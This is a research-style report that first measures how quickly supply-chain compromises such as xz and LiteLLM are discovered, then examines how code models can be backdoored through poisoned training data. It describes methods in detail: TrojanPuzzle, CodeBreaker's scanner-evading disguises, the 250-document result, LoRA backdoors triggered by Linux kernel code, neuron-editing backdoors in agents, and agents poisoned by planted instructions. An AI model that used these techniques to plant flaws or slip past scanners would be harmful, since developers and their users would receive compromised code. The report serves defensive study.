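The newer measurements mostly concern takeovers of trusted packages, and they differ in which events they measure between. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone published malicious releases with a maintainer's stolen login or token, using release and removal times from advisories and postmortems. William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, examined ten supply-chain attacks, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) summarises his result. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) gives exact timings for takeovers of two Python packages. For malware in general, PyPI (2025) publishes only how quickly it reacted after someone reported a package.

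| Source | Sample | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages, mostly imitations, 2015–2019 | Release to public report | Median 67 days, range −1 to 1,216 |
| PyPI | Over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 | Report to response | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24, at most 4 days |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 releases of 15 packages taken over with stolen credentials, 2018–2026 | Release to removal | 36 of 41 within a day |
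| Woodruff | 10 supply-chain attacks | Time in which the attack could spread | 8 of 10 under a week |
| PyPI's incident report | LiteLLM and Telnyx, 2026 | Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min and 3 h 42 min |

Santos-Grueiro set out to test rules that a cautious user could apply, not to measure discovery. One rule, refusing any release less than a day old, would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, so those 36 must have disappeared within a day.

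Popularity probably explains much of the speed of detection. People normally install LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, 15 to 20 million times a week. They downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, and 13 users reported them. The owners of rpc-websocket had abandoned it, so a takeover could go unnoticed for more than three years.

Santos-Grueiro included only attacks that a public account blamed on stolen credentials, so the result applies only to credential theft. Neither xz nor event-stream would qualify, because their maintainers gave the attackers access.

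Mass-produced packages can still last a long time. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads in that period, less than a third of what the malicious LiteLLM releases got in two and a half hours.

It isn't always clear what date to count from when measuring how long a compromise stayed hidden. *ConfuGuard* (2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and estimated that 32 of them had turned malicious five or more days after their first release. Counting from the first release overstates how long the malware went unnoticed in packages that turned malicious later.

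### Who notices?

Sometimes a compromise is found because a user notices a symptom. Slow logins led Freund to the xz backdoor, and a warning about an outdated function eventually exposed event-stream. Most slow programs and odd warnings have innocent causes, though, so finding a compromise this way depends on someone being curious enough to keep looking.

Automated scanners examine packages without waiting for a symptom. In a 37-day trial described in *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a scanner went through 91,949 PyPI packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in a thousand packages, with two false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that another scanner found 219 malicious packages, which PyPI's administrators then confirmed and removed. People had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months.

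Attackers can make scanning harder by writing malware that runs only under certain conditions. In Ohm and colleagues' sample, 41% of packages checked a condition before going further, such as the operating system or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. A scanner that runs the package in an isolated environment may never meet the condition. A scanner that only reads the code can mistake harmless programs for malware, because some legitimate installers also download a script and run it immediately.

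A person who reads a code change can sometimes see what a scanner misses. Ayrton Sparling compared the two copies of flatmap-stream's code, and Sinan Can Demir read the AI agent's proposal to myNetwork. But few people read the code of packages they already trust.

Finally, a registry or research team may get a tip from outside. PyPI lets users report a project as malware and gives extra weight to reports from a trusted group. Reports from this group triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, a package for using a communications company's services. A tip can also uncover a whole campaign. In 2025 a developer complained on Reddit that someone had copied their project, added malicious code and used fake stars to make the copy look popular. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, followed this lead to more than 2,000 malicious repositories of Go code.

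The routes to discovery are hard to rank by importance because one often leads to another. Many of the tips PyPI receives come from researchers who scan the registry, and in both the xz and event-stream cases a symptom led someone to read the code.

### Running code leaves traces

Malicious code has effects on the victim's machine that can expose it. It takes processor time, which can slow down the program that contains it. It relies on functions that may be missing or outdated on some machines, which can cause warnings or crashes. If it sends stolen data to the attacker or fetches further instructions, it has to open a network connection, which security software can record.

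Most malicious packages attack as early as possible. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the newly found packages attacked during installation. Attacking then affects everyone who installs the package, even if they never use it, but any scanner that installs the package also triggers the attack. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) notes that code that doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover. Datadog expects attackers to delay their code more often as users start to wait before installing new releases.

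The LiteLLM figures give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by staying quiet. PyPI received 13 reports for 119,000 downloads, or about one per 9,000. Suppose that each machine on which malware runs has a 1 in 9,000 chance of producing a report. If the malware had run on only 100 machines, the chance of even one report would have been

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{9000}\right)^{100}\approx 1.1\%$$

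This is crude, because one machine can account for many downloads and some users are much more alert than others. But it shows what event-stream's attacker stood to gain by targeting only Copay.

Accidental vulnerabilities last much longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time from an npm package's first vulnerable release until the vulnerability was published in a public database. The median was about 71 months, or almost six years, and critical vulnerabilities were published no sooner than minor ones. A vulnerability is a weakness in code that otherwise works, so it need not slow anything down or contact a server. It may go unnoticed until someone looks for weaknesses or exploits it.

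In this respect, a poisoned training file is more like a vulnerability than like malware. An encryption call that uses ECB mode causes no errors, and in a repository that nobody runs, it can't cause any symptoms. The hours it took to find the LiteLLM and Axios compromises are therefore a poor guide to how long such a file would stay hidden. Six years may be a poor guide too, since researchers have more reason to look for flaws in popular npm packages than in an obscure repository.

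### The cases nobody has found

All of these measurements leave out compromises that are still hidden. They also over-represent short detection times, because a recent compromise can be in the sample only if someone found it quickly. A simple model shows how large the error can be.

Suppose that attackers plant compromises at a steady rate for five years, and that each hidden compromise has a constant discovery rate of 0.5 per year. If researchers could wait until every case was found, the mean time to discovery would be 1/0.5, or two years. Instead, they count only the cases known at the end of the fifth year.

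A compromise that someone planted $a$ years before the count is still hidden with probability $e^{-0.5a}$. The share of all compromises still hidden is the average of this over the five years:

$$\frac{1}{5}\int_0^5 e^{-0.5a}\,da=\frac{1-e^{-2.5}}{2.5}\approx 37\%$$

To get the mean time to discovery of the other 63%, count each compromise only if its discovery time $t$ is shorter than $a$:

$$\frac{\int_0^5\int_0^a t\cdot 0.5e^{-0.5t}\,dt\,da}{\int_0^5\left(1-e^{-0.5a}\right)da}\approx 1.1\text{ years}$$

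The researchers would see an average of 1.1 years when the true mean is two. For compromises that are harder to find, the error gets much worse:

| Discovery rate per year | True mean | Still hidden after five years | Mean of the known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 2% | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 37% | 1.1 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 79% | 1.5 years |

When the true mean time to discovery rises from two years to ten, the mean for known cases barely changes. In this model it cannot exceed 1.7 years, a third of the study period, however well attackers hide their work. Known cases that took about a year to find are therefore compatible with compromises that last a decade on average.

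Compromises are discovered at different rates, from noisy ones like LiteLLM to quiet ones like a forgotten backdoor. Known cases include nearly all of the noisy ones but few of the quiet ones, so their average time to discovery is a poor estimate for the quiet ones. The error can be small for mass-produced malware that runs at installation, as the top row of the table suggests. But Ohm and colleagues last updated their dataset in January 2020, so their 67-day median leaves out every package from 2015 to 2019 that was discovered later.

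Searches in places that few people had checked do turn up unknown cases. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) used a language model to scan 120,000 GitHub repositories and found 564 previously unknown malicious ones, or about one in 213. The scan cost $338. Developers of code models collect training data from repositories like these, which a scan of npm or PyPI doesn't cover.

Bae and Yagemann found something similar when they searched for the Go campaign in two ways. They first searched GitHub by hand, following the accounts that had given malicious projects fake stars. They then scanned the modules, as Go calls its packages, that had passed through Go's public download service. The scan found 2,289 malicious module versions, of which the manual search had caught only 390. The manual search could find only projects that were still on GitHub and were connected to the accounts they were following.

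The repositories found in these scans contained malware that a program could recognise, and the Go attackers mass-produced theirs. These findings therefore don't show that there are other patient infiltrations like the one in xz.

### Copies that outlive their exposure

Copies of compromised code can stay in circulation after the compromise is discovered. Go's download service keeps a copy of each module it has served so that programs can be built the same way years later. In June 2025, Bae and Yagemann found that 74 of the malicious repositories had disappeared from GitHub, but a month later the service still supplied all 74 modules. After the researchers reported the campaign, the Go team dealt with 1,377 malicious versions.

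Malicious Python packages can survive in a similar way on mirrors, the servers that keep copies of PyPI for other users. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 such packages on mirrors.

Even the xz backdoor was still available in places more than 16 months after Freund disclosed it. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that more than 35 Docker images on the public site Docker Hub contained the backdoor. A Docker image bundles a program with the system files it needs, and developers often build new images on top of old ones. Twelve of the affected images were Debian's own from March 2024, and others had inherited the backdoor from them.

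Binarly, a security company, asked Debian to remove the images, but they stayed up. The danger is limited, because an attacker would need the private key and a way to reach a machine that runs one of these images with SSH switched on. Users should also have moved to newer images by now. Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub and only images based on Debian, so the 35 images it found are a minimum.

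Collections of training code also keep old versions of files. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, the predecessor of the dataset that Hugging Face released in 2026. The study compared its files with World of Code, an archive of the change histories of most public projects. For each file version in the dataset, it checked whether any project had later replaced that version, and whether the note on the change cited a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

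The smallest and most heavily cleaned edition of the dataset contained about 87 million file versions. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 19,944 of them had a newer version that fixed a known vulnerability, and the fixes cited 6,947 different CVEs. This is only about one in 4,400, but the cleaning left these old versions in even though their fixes were public.

Copying is a likely reason that The Stack v2 contains outdated files. When a project fixes a file, copies that other developers made earlier stay unfixed, and a dataset can include one of those. Many of the newer versions had existed for years. Their median date was June 2020, across all the outdated file versions in the study and not just the vulnerable ones, while The Stack v2 dates from 2024.

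The count is approximate. A change that cites a CVE may also touch harmless files, and many security fixes don't cite one. Jahanshahi and Mockus also assumed, without testing, that flawed training files make a model write flawed code. They counted known vulnerabilities, which they had not identified as malicious. But the same copying would help someone who planted a flawed file on purpose, because copies could still end up in a training set after the original project found and fixed the flaw.

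## What would an attacker have to do to poison a code model?

Making a model suggest a flaw to the right person is harder than getting a flawed file into its training data. An attacker who starts by publishing code has to complete six steps:

| Step | What could stop the attacker | What the experiments below cover |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the code | A maintainer rejects it, or the host deletes it | Nothing |
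| Have it collected | Dataset builders skip the repository | Nothing |
| Have it survive filtering | A scanner or deduplication script removes it | Whether particular scanners catch the files |
| Have the model learn the behaviour | Clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones | A great deal, often on small models |
| Have the behaviour survive later training | Later examples overwrite it | A little, with mixed results |
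| Have a victim meet the trigger and accept the output | The victim works on something else, or spots the flaw | One laboratory study of 30 developers |

Researchers usually add poisoned files to a dataset themselves, train a model on it and look at what it writes. Publishing dangerous code and waiting for a company to train on it would put strangers at risk. None of these experiments followed a file from a public repository to a victim.

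### Getting into the training set

An attacker can publish poisoned code in their own repository or try to get it into someone else's popular project. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, describe both routes. In a popular project, a maintainer must accept the change. An attacker who uses their own repository can pay a service to create accounts that star and follow it, hoping that dataset builders who look for popular code will include it. Wang and colleagues consider both routes laborious and uncertain, and expect them to poison only a very small share of a dataset.

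A repository's popularity matters less for the broadest datasets. Hugging Face collected 224 million repositories for The Stack v3, and most of them can't have been well known.

Filtering would remove some of the poisoned files, but an attacker can make up for random losses by publishing more. In UltraData-Code, about 51% of the files survived cleaning and deduplication. If each poisoned file had the same odds, an attacker who needed 250 to survive would have to publish about 490 (250/0.51), which is not much extra work.

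A filter that detects a feature the poisoned files share is a bigger problem for the attacker, because it can remove all of them at once. Poisoned files tend to resemble each other, since they all have to teach the same association. Much of the early research on poisoning code models was therefore about hiding the resemblance, or at least the flaw.

### Three generations of attacks on code completion

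Schuster and colleagues poisoned a code completer so that it would suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode. They did not try to hide the insecure setting, which appeared in their poisoned files as ordinary code that a scanner could find.

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, tried to get past such scanners. One of their test cases was Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Flask has a safe function for filling a page template with a user's data, but programmers can also call the underlying template library directly, which is less safe. The attacker wants the model to suggest the direct call. Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns, already had a rule that found every file the researchers poisoned using Schuster's method.

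They then tried two ways around this. The first, Covert, puts the insecure code in comments and documentation strings, the explanatory text in a program that scanners usually skip but models train on. The second, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves out a suspicious word. Each poisoned example replaces that word with a random one and repeats the random word elsewhere in the text, so the model learns to copy a word from one position to the other. The victim's file already has the missing word in the position the model copies from. In the Flask case, more than 98% of the relevant files in the researchers' dataset had the word in an import line.

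The researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million parameters. They then gave the model unfinished programs in which the flaw could occur and counted how many led to at least one insecure suggestion. The results are averages over four kinds of vulnerability:

| Attack | At least one insecure suggestion in 10 | At least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster's method, extended to longer suggestions | 41.88% | 56.88% |
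| Covert | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% |

Hiding the code in comments barely reduced the attack's success rate, while leaving out a word halved the rate for ten suggestions. These rates count a program as affected if at least one of its ten suggestions was insecure, but a programmer normally looks at only one or two. For Schuster's method, the share of all suggestions that were insecure lies somewhere between about 4%, if each affected program produced exactly one insecure suggestion, and 42%, if all ten were insecure each time.

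*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in Covert and TrojanPuzzle. A developer may strip comments from the data before training, which removes the poison. And when the model writes the insecure call into a program, the call is ordinary code rather than a comment, so a scanner can catch it.

Yan and colleagues' own attack, CodeBreaker, disguises the flaw in working code. They had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code repeatedly, keeping the flaw and changing as little as possible, until scanners no longer detected it. The scanners were five static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it. They also tried to evade detection by language models, including GPT-4. A model trained on the disguised code learns to write the flaw in the same disguise, which can therefore get past both the scan of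 the training data and the later scan of the victim's program. Yan and colleagues analysed detection rules for 247 vulnerabilities, tested the disguises on 15 and ran full attacks with three.

Code disguised to get past a scanner may still look odd to a person. In the Flask example, the code loads the template library in a roundabout way, and an experienced reviewer might ask why.

All three attacks poisoned fine-tuning data, where 0.2% can be a few hundred files. In a pretraining set the size of The Stack v3 (4.9 trillion tokens), 0.2% would be almost 10 billion tokens, which seems far too much to slip in unnoticed. If success depended on the poisoned share, the size of their training data would protect large models.

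### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such protection. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion training tokens. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

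A successfully poisoned model would write normally until a trigger string appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted an increase of at least 50 as success.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising the scores by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, trained on the usual amount of text, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, but this made little difference to the attack.

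One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another is that the extra clean text almost never contains the trigger string, so gibberish still follows the string nearly every time it appears in training.

Souly and colleagues also tested more complex behaviours than producing noise. In one experiment, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when trigger words followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

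Whether a backdoor would survive later training was less certain. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

### Why insecure code may take more

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, because any nonsense will do. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the model for a task. An insecure code suggestion is harder, since it has to fit the victim's program, with the right variables and correct syntax, and contain a particular flaw. Anthropic, which took part in the research, wrote in a blog post that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for "more complex behaviors, such as backdooring code" (quoted in Briefly's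 *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*).

Choosing a trigger is also difficult, because a context that occurs naturally in the victim's code is likely to occur in clean training files too, usually with the secure line of code.

A crude calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a code model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If $p$ poisoned files and $c$ clean files share the trigger's context, it will write the insecure line with probability

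$$P(\text{insecure})=\frac{p}{p+c}$$

With 250 poisoned files and invented numbers of clean ones:

| Trigger | Clean files with the same context | Probability of the insecure line |
|---|---|---|
| A string that the attacker made up | 0 | 100% |
| A line typical of one small project | 50 | 83% |
| A common programming task | 10,000 | 2.4% |

Real models generalise from context instead of counting files, so the true figures would differ. But the calculation suggests that 250 documents might remain enough for a rare trigger, while a common one would need more poison as datasets grew. This would make it easier to harm one project than to weaken everybody's encryption, although fewer people would encounter a rare trigger.

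### Twenty poisoned examples in a code model

Wang and colleagues tested code models with very small amounts of poisoned data, though their models summarised code rather than writing it. Earlier studies had mostly poisoned more than 1% of the data. Wang and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because an attacker would have to alter more than 5,000 examples in a dataset of 500,000.

Researchers fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on Java functions paired with short descriptions. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, in the simplest case a line of code that can never run, and a false description saying that the function safely loads training data. Twenty poisoned examples among 454,451, or 0.004%, were enough to teach a model to produce the false description when the trigger was present. With 20 among 300,000, the false description appeared in more than 80% of tests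 that contained the trigger. A common method for finding poisoned data caught none of the poisoned examples.

Some companies use such summaries to help reviewers decide whether to accept a change, so an attacker who submits malicious code could supply the trigger along with it.

Two other results help explain when so little poison is enough. Triggers made of rarer tokens worked better and set off the behaviour by mistake less often, as expected if clean examples compete with poisoned ones. Training in small batches also helped the attacker. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and a small one has fewer clean examples to dilute the effect of a poisoned one. When 0.05% of the data was poisoned, a fixed trigger worked in over 30% of tests on CodeT5 with batches of a single example, and in none with larger batches.

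But the planted output was the same sentence every time, so the models only had to memorise it. Twenty examples might not teach a model to write a flaw that fits many different programs.

### Poisoning a model after its release

In 2026, several researchers poisoned open-weight models they had downloaded, instead of going through the public web. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, change them and upload them again under a new name.

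Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, describes the most detailed of these demonstrations in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He added a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it, to each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models had 8 to 117 billion parameters. They were meant to repair security bugs in any program, but also to add a harmless line that prints "Hacked" when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

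Most training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were repairs to the Linux kernel with the extra line. The others were clean repairs, many of them to similar code in other operating systems, so the models had to learn to recognise Linux in particular.

Mada reports that, on 941 test prompts, each poisoned model fixed the bug every time and added the line to every repair in the Linux kernel but to none elsewhere. Of the kernel prompts, 463 were based on four files he had kept out of training. Poisoning each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30.

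This is good evidence that a whole project can act as a trigger, without a secret word, and that the method works on fairly large and recent models. It is little help in estimating how few examples an attacker needs. Mada mentions the results with 250 documents and 20 samples, but 32% of his own training examples were poisoned. The extra line was always the same and did no damage. AISLE sells security software for use with open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in people seeing them as at risk, and it published the results on its own blog.

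Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep's developer, needed fewer examples and planted a real flaw. As Digital Trends reported in July 2026, she first trained an open-weight model to ignore instructions about JavaScript coding conventions. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. Digital Trends doesn't say how many clean examples she used or how often the model wrote the flaw, so her ten examples are hard to compare with the 20 or 250 in the other experiments.

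In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about agents that write and run code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make such agents run an attacker's code. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), another Microsoft team developed a method called Lazarus that needs no training data. It plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units in the model. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker must be able to alter the stored model, for instance through a compromised account.

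### Why fine-tuning data is the stronger position

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data doesn't have to rely on someone else to collect the poisoned files and keep them through filtering, as an attacker who publishes them on GitHub does. If fine-tuning is the last stage, no later training can weaken the planted behaviour.

The attacker also decides how much poison the model gets. Almost one example in three was poisoned in Mada's training set, compared with about one token in 620,000 for the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 poisoned documents. Controlling the clean examples is just as useful, because they teach the model where to behave normally. Someone who publishes on GitHub can add clean examples too, as Schuster and colleagues proposed, but can't remove other people's.

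Most importantly, an attacker who has the fine-tuning data and the model can test the result. If the trigger fails, or if the model inserts the flaw everywhere, they can change the examples and try again for another $30. An attacker who publishes poisoned files on GitHub may wait a year or more for a new model, won't know whether it trained on them, and has to start again if the attack fails.

The hard part is getting into this position. Anyone can upload a poisoned model, but victims have to choose it over the original. An attacker who poisons a dataset has the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that most practitioners use datasets from a few elite institutions. The attacker could instead try to get inside a company that makes popular models. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate,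 but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

Public material can also reach fine-tuning data without an insider. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that a company fine-tunes on code from GitHub, and UltraData-Code turns some public files into exercises for later training stages. *Malice in Agentland* describes a newer route through agent training. Developers sometimes record one agent carrying out tasks on websites or with other tools, then fine-tune another agent on the recordings. An attacker can plant instructions where the first agent will come across them. If it obeys, its bad behaviour becomes a training example, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset.

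### Would a programmer notice?

A poisoned model can do harm only if someone uses the code it writes. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested whether programmers would catch the flaws in such code. The study divided 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into three groups. One group had a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, another had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description in English, and the third had no AI tool. Each developer had to write three short programs, one to encrypt data, one to query a database and one to look up an internet address.

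Developers who could ask for code in English accepted the poisoned suggestion in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, and 70% to 100% of their programs were vulnerable. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of programs were vulnerable. The English-language group was more prone to include insecure code than either of the other two groups. Oh et al. think such tools encourage people to copy code without reviewing or understanding it. A programmer who is given a whole program also makes fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to notice a problem.

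The groups were small. If each had ten people, one developer could shift a group's result by ten percentage points. The tasks were also short lab exercises, whereas flaws in real projects may still have to get past a colleague's review or an automated scan.

In a separate online survey of 238 people, most of them computer science students, Oh and colleagues found that respondents tended to overlook the risk of poisoning. They often trusted code from AI tools, especially completion tools. Perhaps a suggestion of one line or one setting looks too small to check, though a single setting, such as ECB mode, can make encryption insecure.

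Programmers also accept plenty of insecure code that nobody planted. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable, though the researchers had not poisoned it. A criminal who will exploit any flaw in any program may therefore have little reason to poison a model. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who wants a particular flaw in a particular project, and people would probably mistake that flaw for an ordinary error.

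The participants in the study could read the code before using it. Users may not get that chance when an agent runs commands itself. In Microsoft's Lazarus example, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code during a routine task, using the permissions it already had.

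## Where does the comparison with xz hold, and where does it break?

Stephen Magill of Sonatype gives the fullest comparison between xz and poisoned training data in his conference talk *Attacks from Wonderland* (2024). He traces both ideas to "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the Turing Award lecture that Unix co-creator Ken Thompson published in 1984.

The lecture describes an attack through a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually translate a new version of a compiler with the previous one. Thompson's malicious compiler watches for two programs:

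- When it translates the login program, it adds a secret way past the password check.
- When it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds the code that does both of these things.

From then on the source code of both programs can be perfectly clean, and someone who reads every line of it will find nothing.

Thompson remarked that he could have picked "any program-handling program such as an assembler, a loader, or even microcode". The xz backdoor started from the loader, which connects a program to its libraries. Magill adds code models to the list because they also produce programs. A poisoned model acts one step earlier than Thompson's compiler, by writing flawed source code that an uncompromised compiler then translates correctly.

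The comparison works well for inspection, because a model's parameters are about as hard to read as a compiled program. It works less well for the attacker's position. Thompson's attacker controls the compiler, and the nearest equivalent is someone who trains a model and hands it to the victim. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies only data and the victim trains the model. Someone who publishes poisoned files on GitHub is in this weaker position.

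Thompson's compiler also copies its backdoor exactly into every later compiler. Models might do something similar, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a poisoned agent could pass on its behaviour this way. He cites an experiment in which a model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the two models had the same base model. A later model would also inherit at most a tendency. If each generation had a 50% chance of picking it up from the last, it would have about a 6% chance of surviving four generations.

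### Seven differences

| Point | xz | Poisoned public code | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Collin had to hand over commit and release rights | Anyone can publish, but dataset builders choose the files | Poisoner |
| Timing | Jia Tan chose the release date | Developers choose when to collect and train | xz attacker |
| Targets | Any affected server the attacker could reach, one at a time | Whoever meets the trigger while using a poisoned model | xz attacker |
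| Use by others | Only with the private key | Usually open to anyone who knows the trigger or the flaw | xz attacker |
| Feedback | Jia Tan could test a release before publishing it | None until a new model comes out | xz attacker |
| Symptoms | Slow logins and Valgrind errors | None from the files themselves | Poisoner |
| Repair | Go back to an older version | Replace or retrain the model, and check the code it wrote | Poisoner |

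Jia Tan spent much of the time on xz gaining permission, so the need for permission bears directly on whether a poisoner would take years. Timing and feedback matter because they let an attacker notice and correct mistakes.

### Publishing needs nobody's consent

Jia Tan took 427 days to get from the first patch to the first proof of commit access. A poisoner can publish a repository within minutes, without winning over a tired maintainer, but then has to get it past a dataset builder's filter. An attacker can't befriend or pressure a filter, but the filter also doesn't detect when a stranger is too eager, as a maintainer might.

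Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much such filters let through. They studied comments on ordinary web pages, and inserted their test comments into saved copies of pages so as not to harm real sites. The chance that a poisoned comment reaches the training data is the product of three stages:

$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

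Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for form, language and quality.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker skipped those pages and every comment form accepted the post, about 6,300 comments would be enough. These figures come from one set of filters for web text, so the odds for code could be quite different. But an attacker who owns a repository doesn't need a comment form, and automating thousands of uploads takes much less work than the two years the xz attacker spent as a volunteer.

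### Text that never runs

The xz backdoor was discovered because it ran. A poisoned training file can work without ever running, and it doesn't even have to contain code. Hu and colleagues trained agents on pretraining data poisoned with two kinds of document. One imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the attacker's command, and the other stated, for instance in a note describing a software change, that a certain situation called for that command. The statements worked far better. On the largest model, with the more successful of two triggers, they led the model to produce the command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

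A poisoned model may later show signs of the attack. If an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program, security software can detect the network connection, just as it can with a malicious package, but a model that suggests a weak encryption setting leaves no such trace. A clumsy attack can also make the model perform worse, although in Hu and colleagues' experiment the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean one.

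### Each new model is another chance

An unrelated change in the project can undo an infiltrator's work while they wait. Poisoned files usually stay in place once published, and the attacker gets another chance each time a developer trains a new model from fresh data.

Suppose that a developer trains five models over several years, and that each training run has a 20% chance of absorbing the poison. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model absorbs it is

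$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

The poisoner does no extra work for the later runs, whereas Jia Tan had to keep writing patches and answering emails. A poisoner could therefore wait for years without being especially determined.

But the runs probably aren't independent. Developers reuse their filters, and a filter that rejects a file once will probably reject it again. Let $f$ be the chance that the filter accepts this kind of file at all, and $s$ the chance that a run absorbs the poison if it does. The probability of at least one success in five runs is then

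$$P = f\left(1-(1-s)^5\right)$$

In each row of this table, the chance of success in the first run is still 20%:

| Filter accepts the files ($f$) | Success per run if it does ($s$) | At least one success in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the probability depends only on the filter, so four more attempts do not raise it. It cannot exceed $f$, however many models the developer trains.

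Graf and colleagues found a real example of this in advertisements. An attacker can buy space for text on thousands of pages, but standard web crawlers save a page before its advertisements load, so the text never gets into the data, no matter how many times the page is crawled.

An attacker can improve the odds by publishing many different kinds of files, or by testing them privately against filters that developers have made public. Changing the files after a failure is harder, because the attacker may not know which step failed.

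Models that share an ancestor aren't independent chances for an attacker either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites the published account of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor made by further training another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. Poison in Kimi K2.5 could therefore reach the users of both models, but if Kimi K2.5 weren't poisoned, Composer 2 could pick up poison only from Cursor's own training data.

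A successful attack may not last long. At a 20% success rate per training run, an attacker would wait five runs on average for the first poisoned model, and the next model would probably be clean. Users who upgraded would lose the backdoor, though any flawed code they had already accepted would stay in their programs.

### What the xz attacker could control

Jia Tan could choose when to publish a release and could fix it when something went wrong. Someone poisoning a code model has almost none of this control. Banerjee calls the tactic "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the data gets through filtering, whether a developer selects it, or what the model learns from it.

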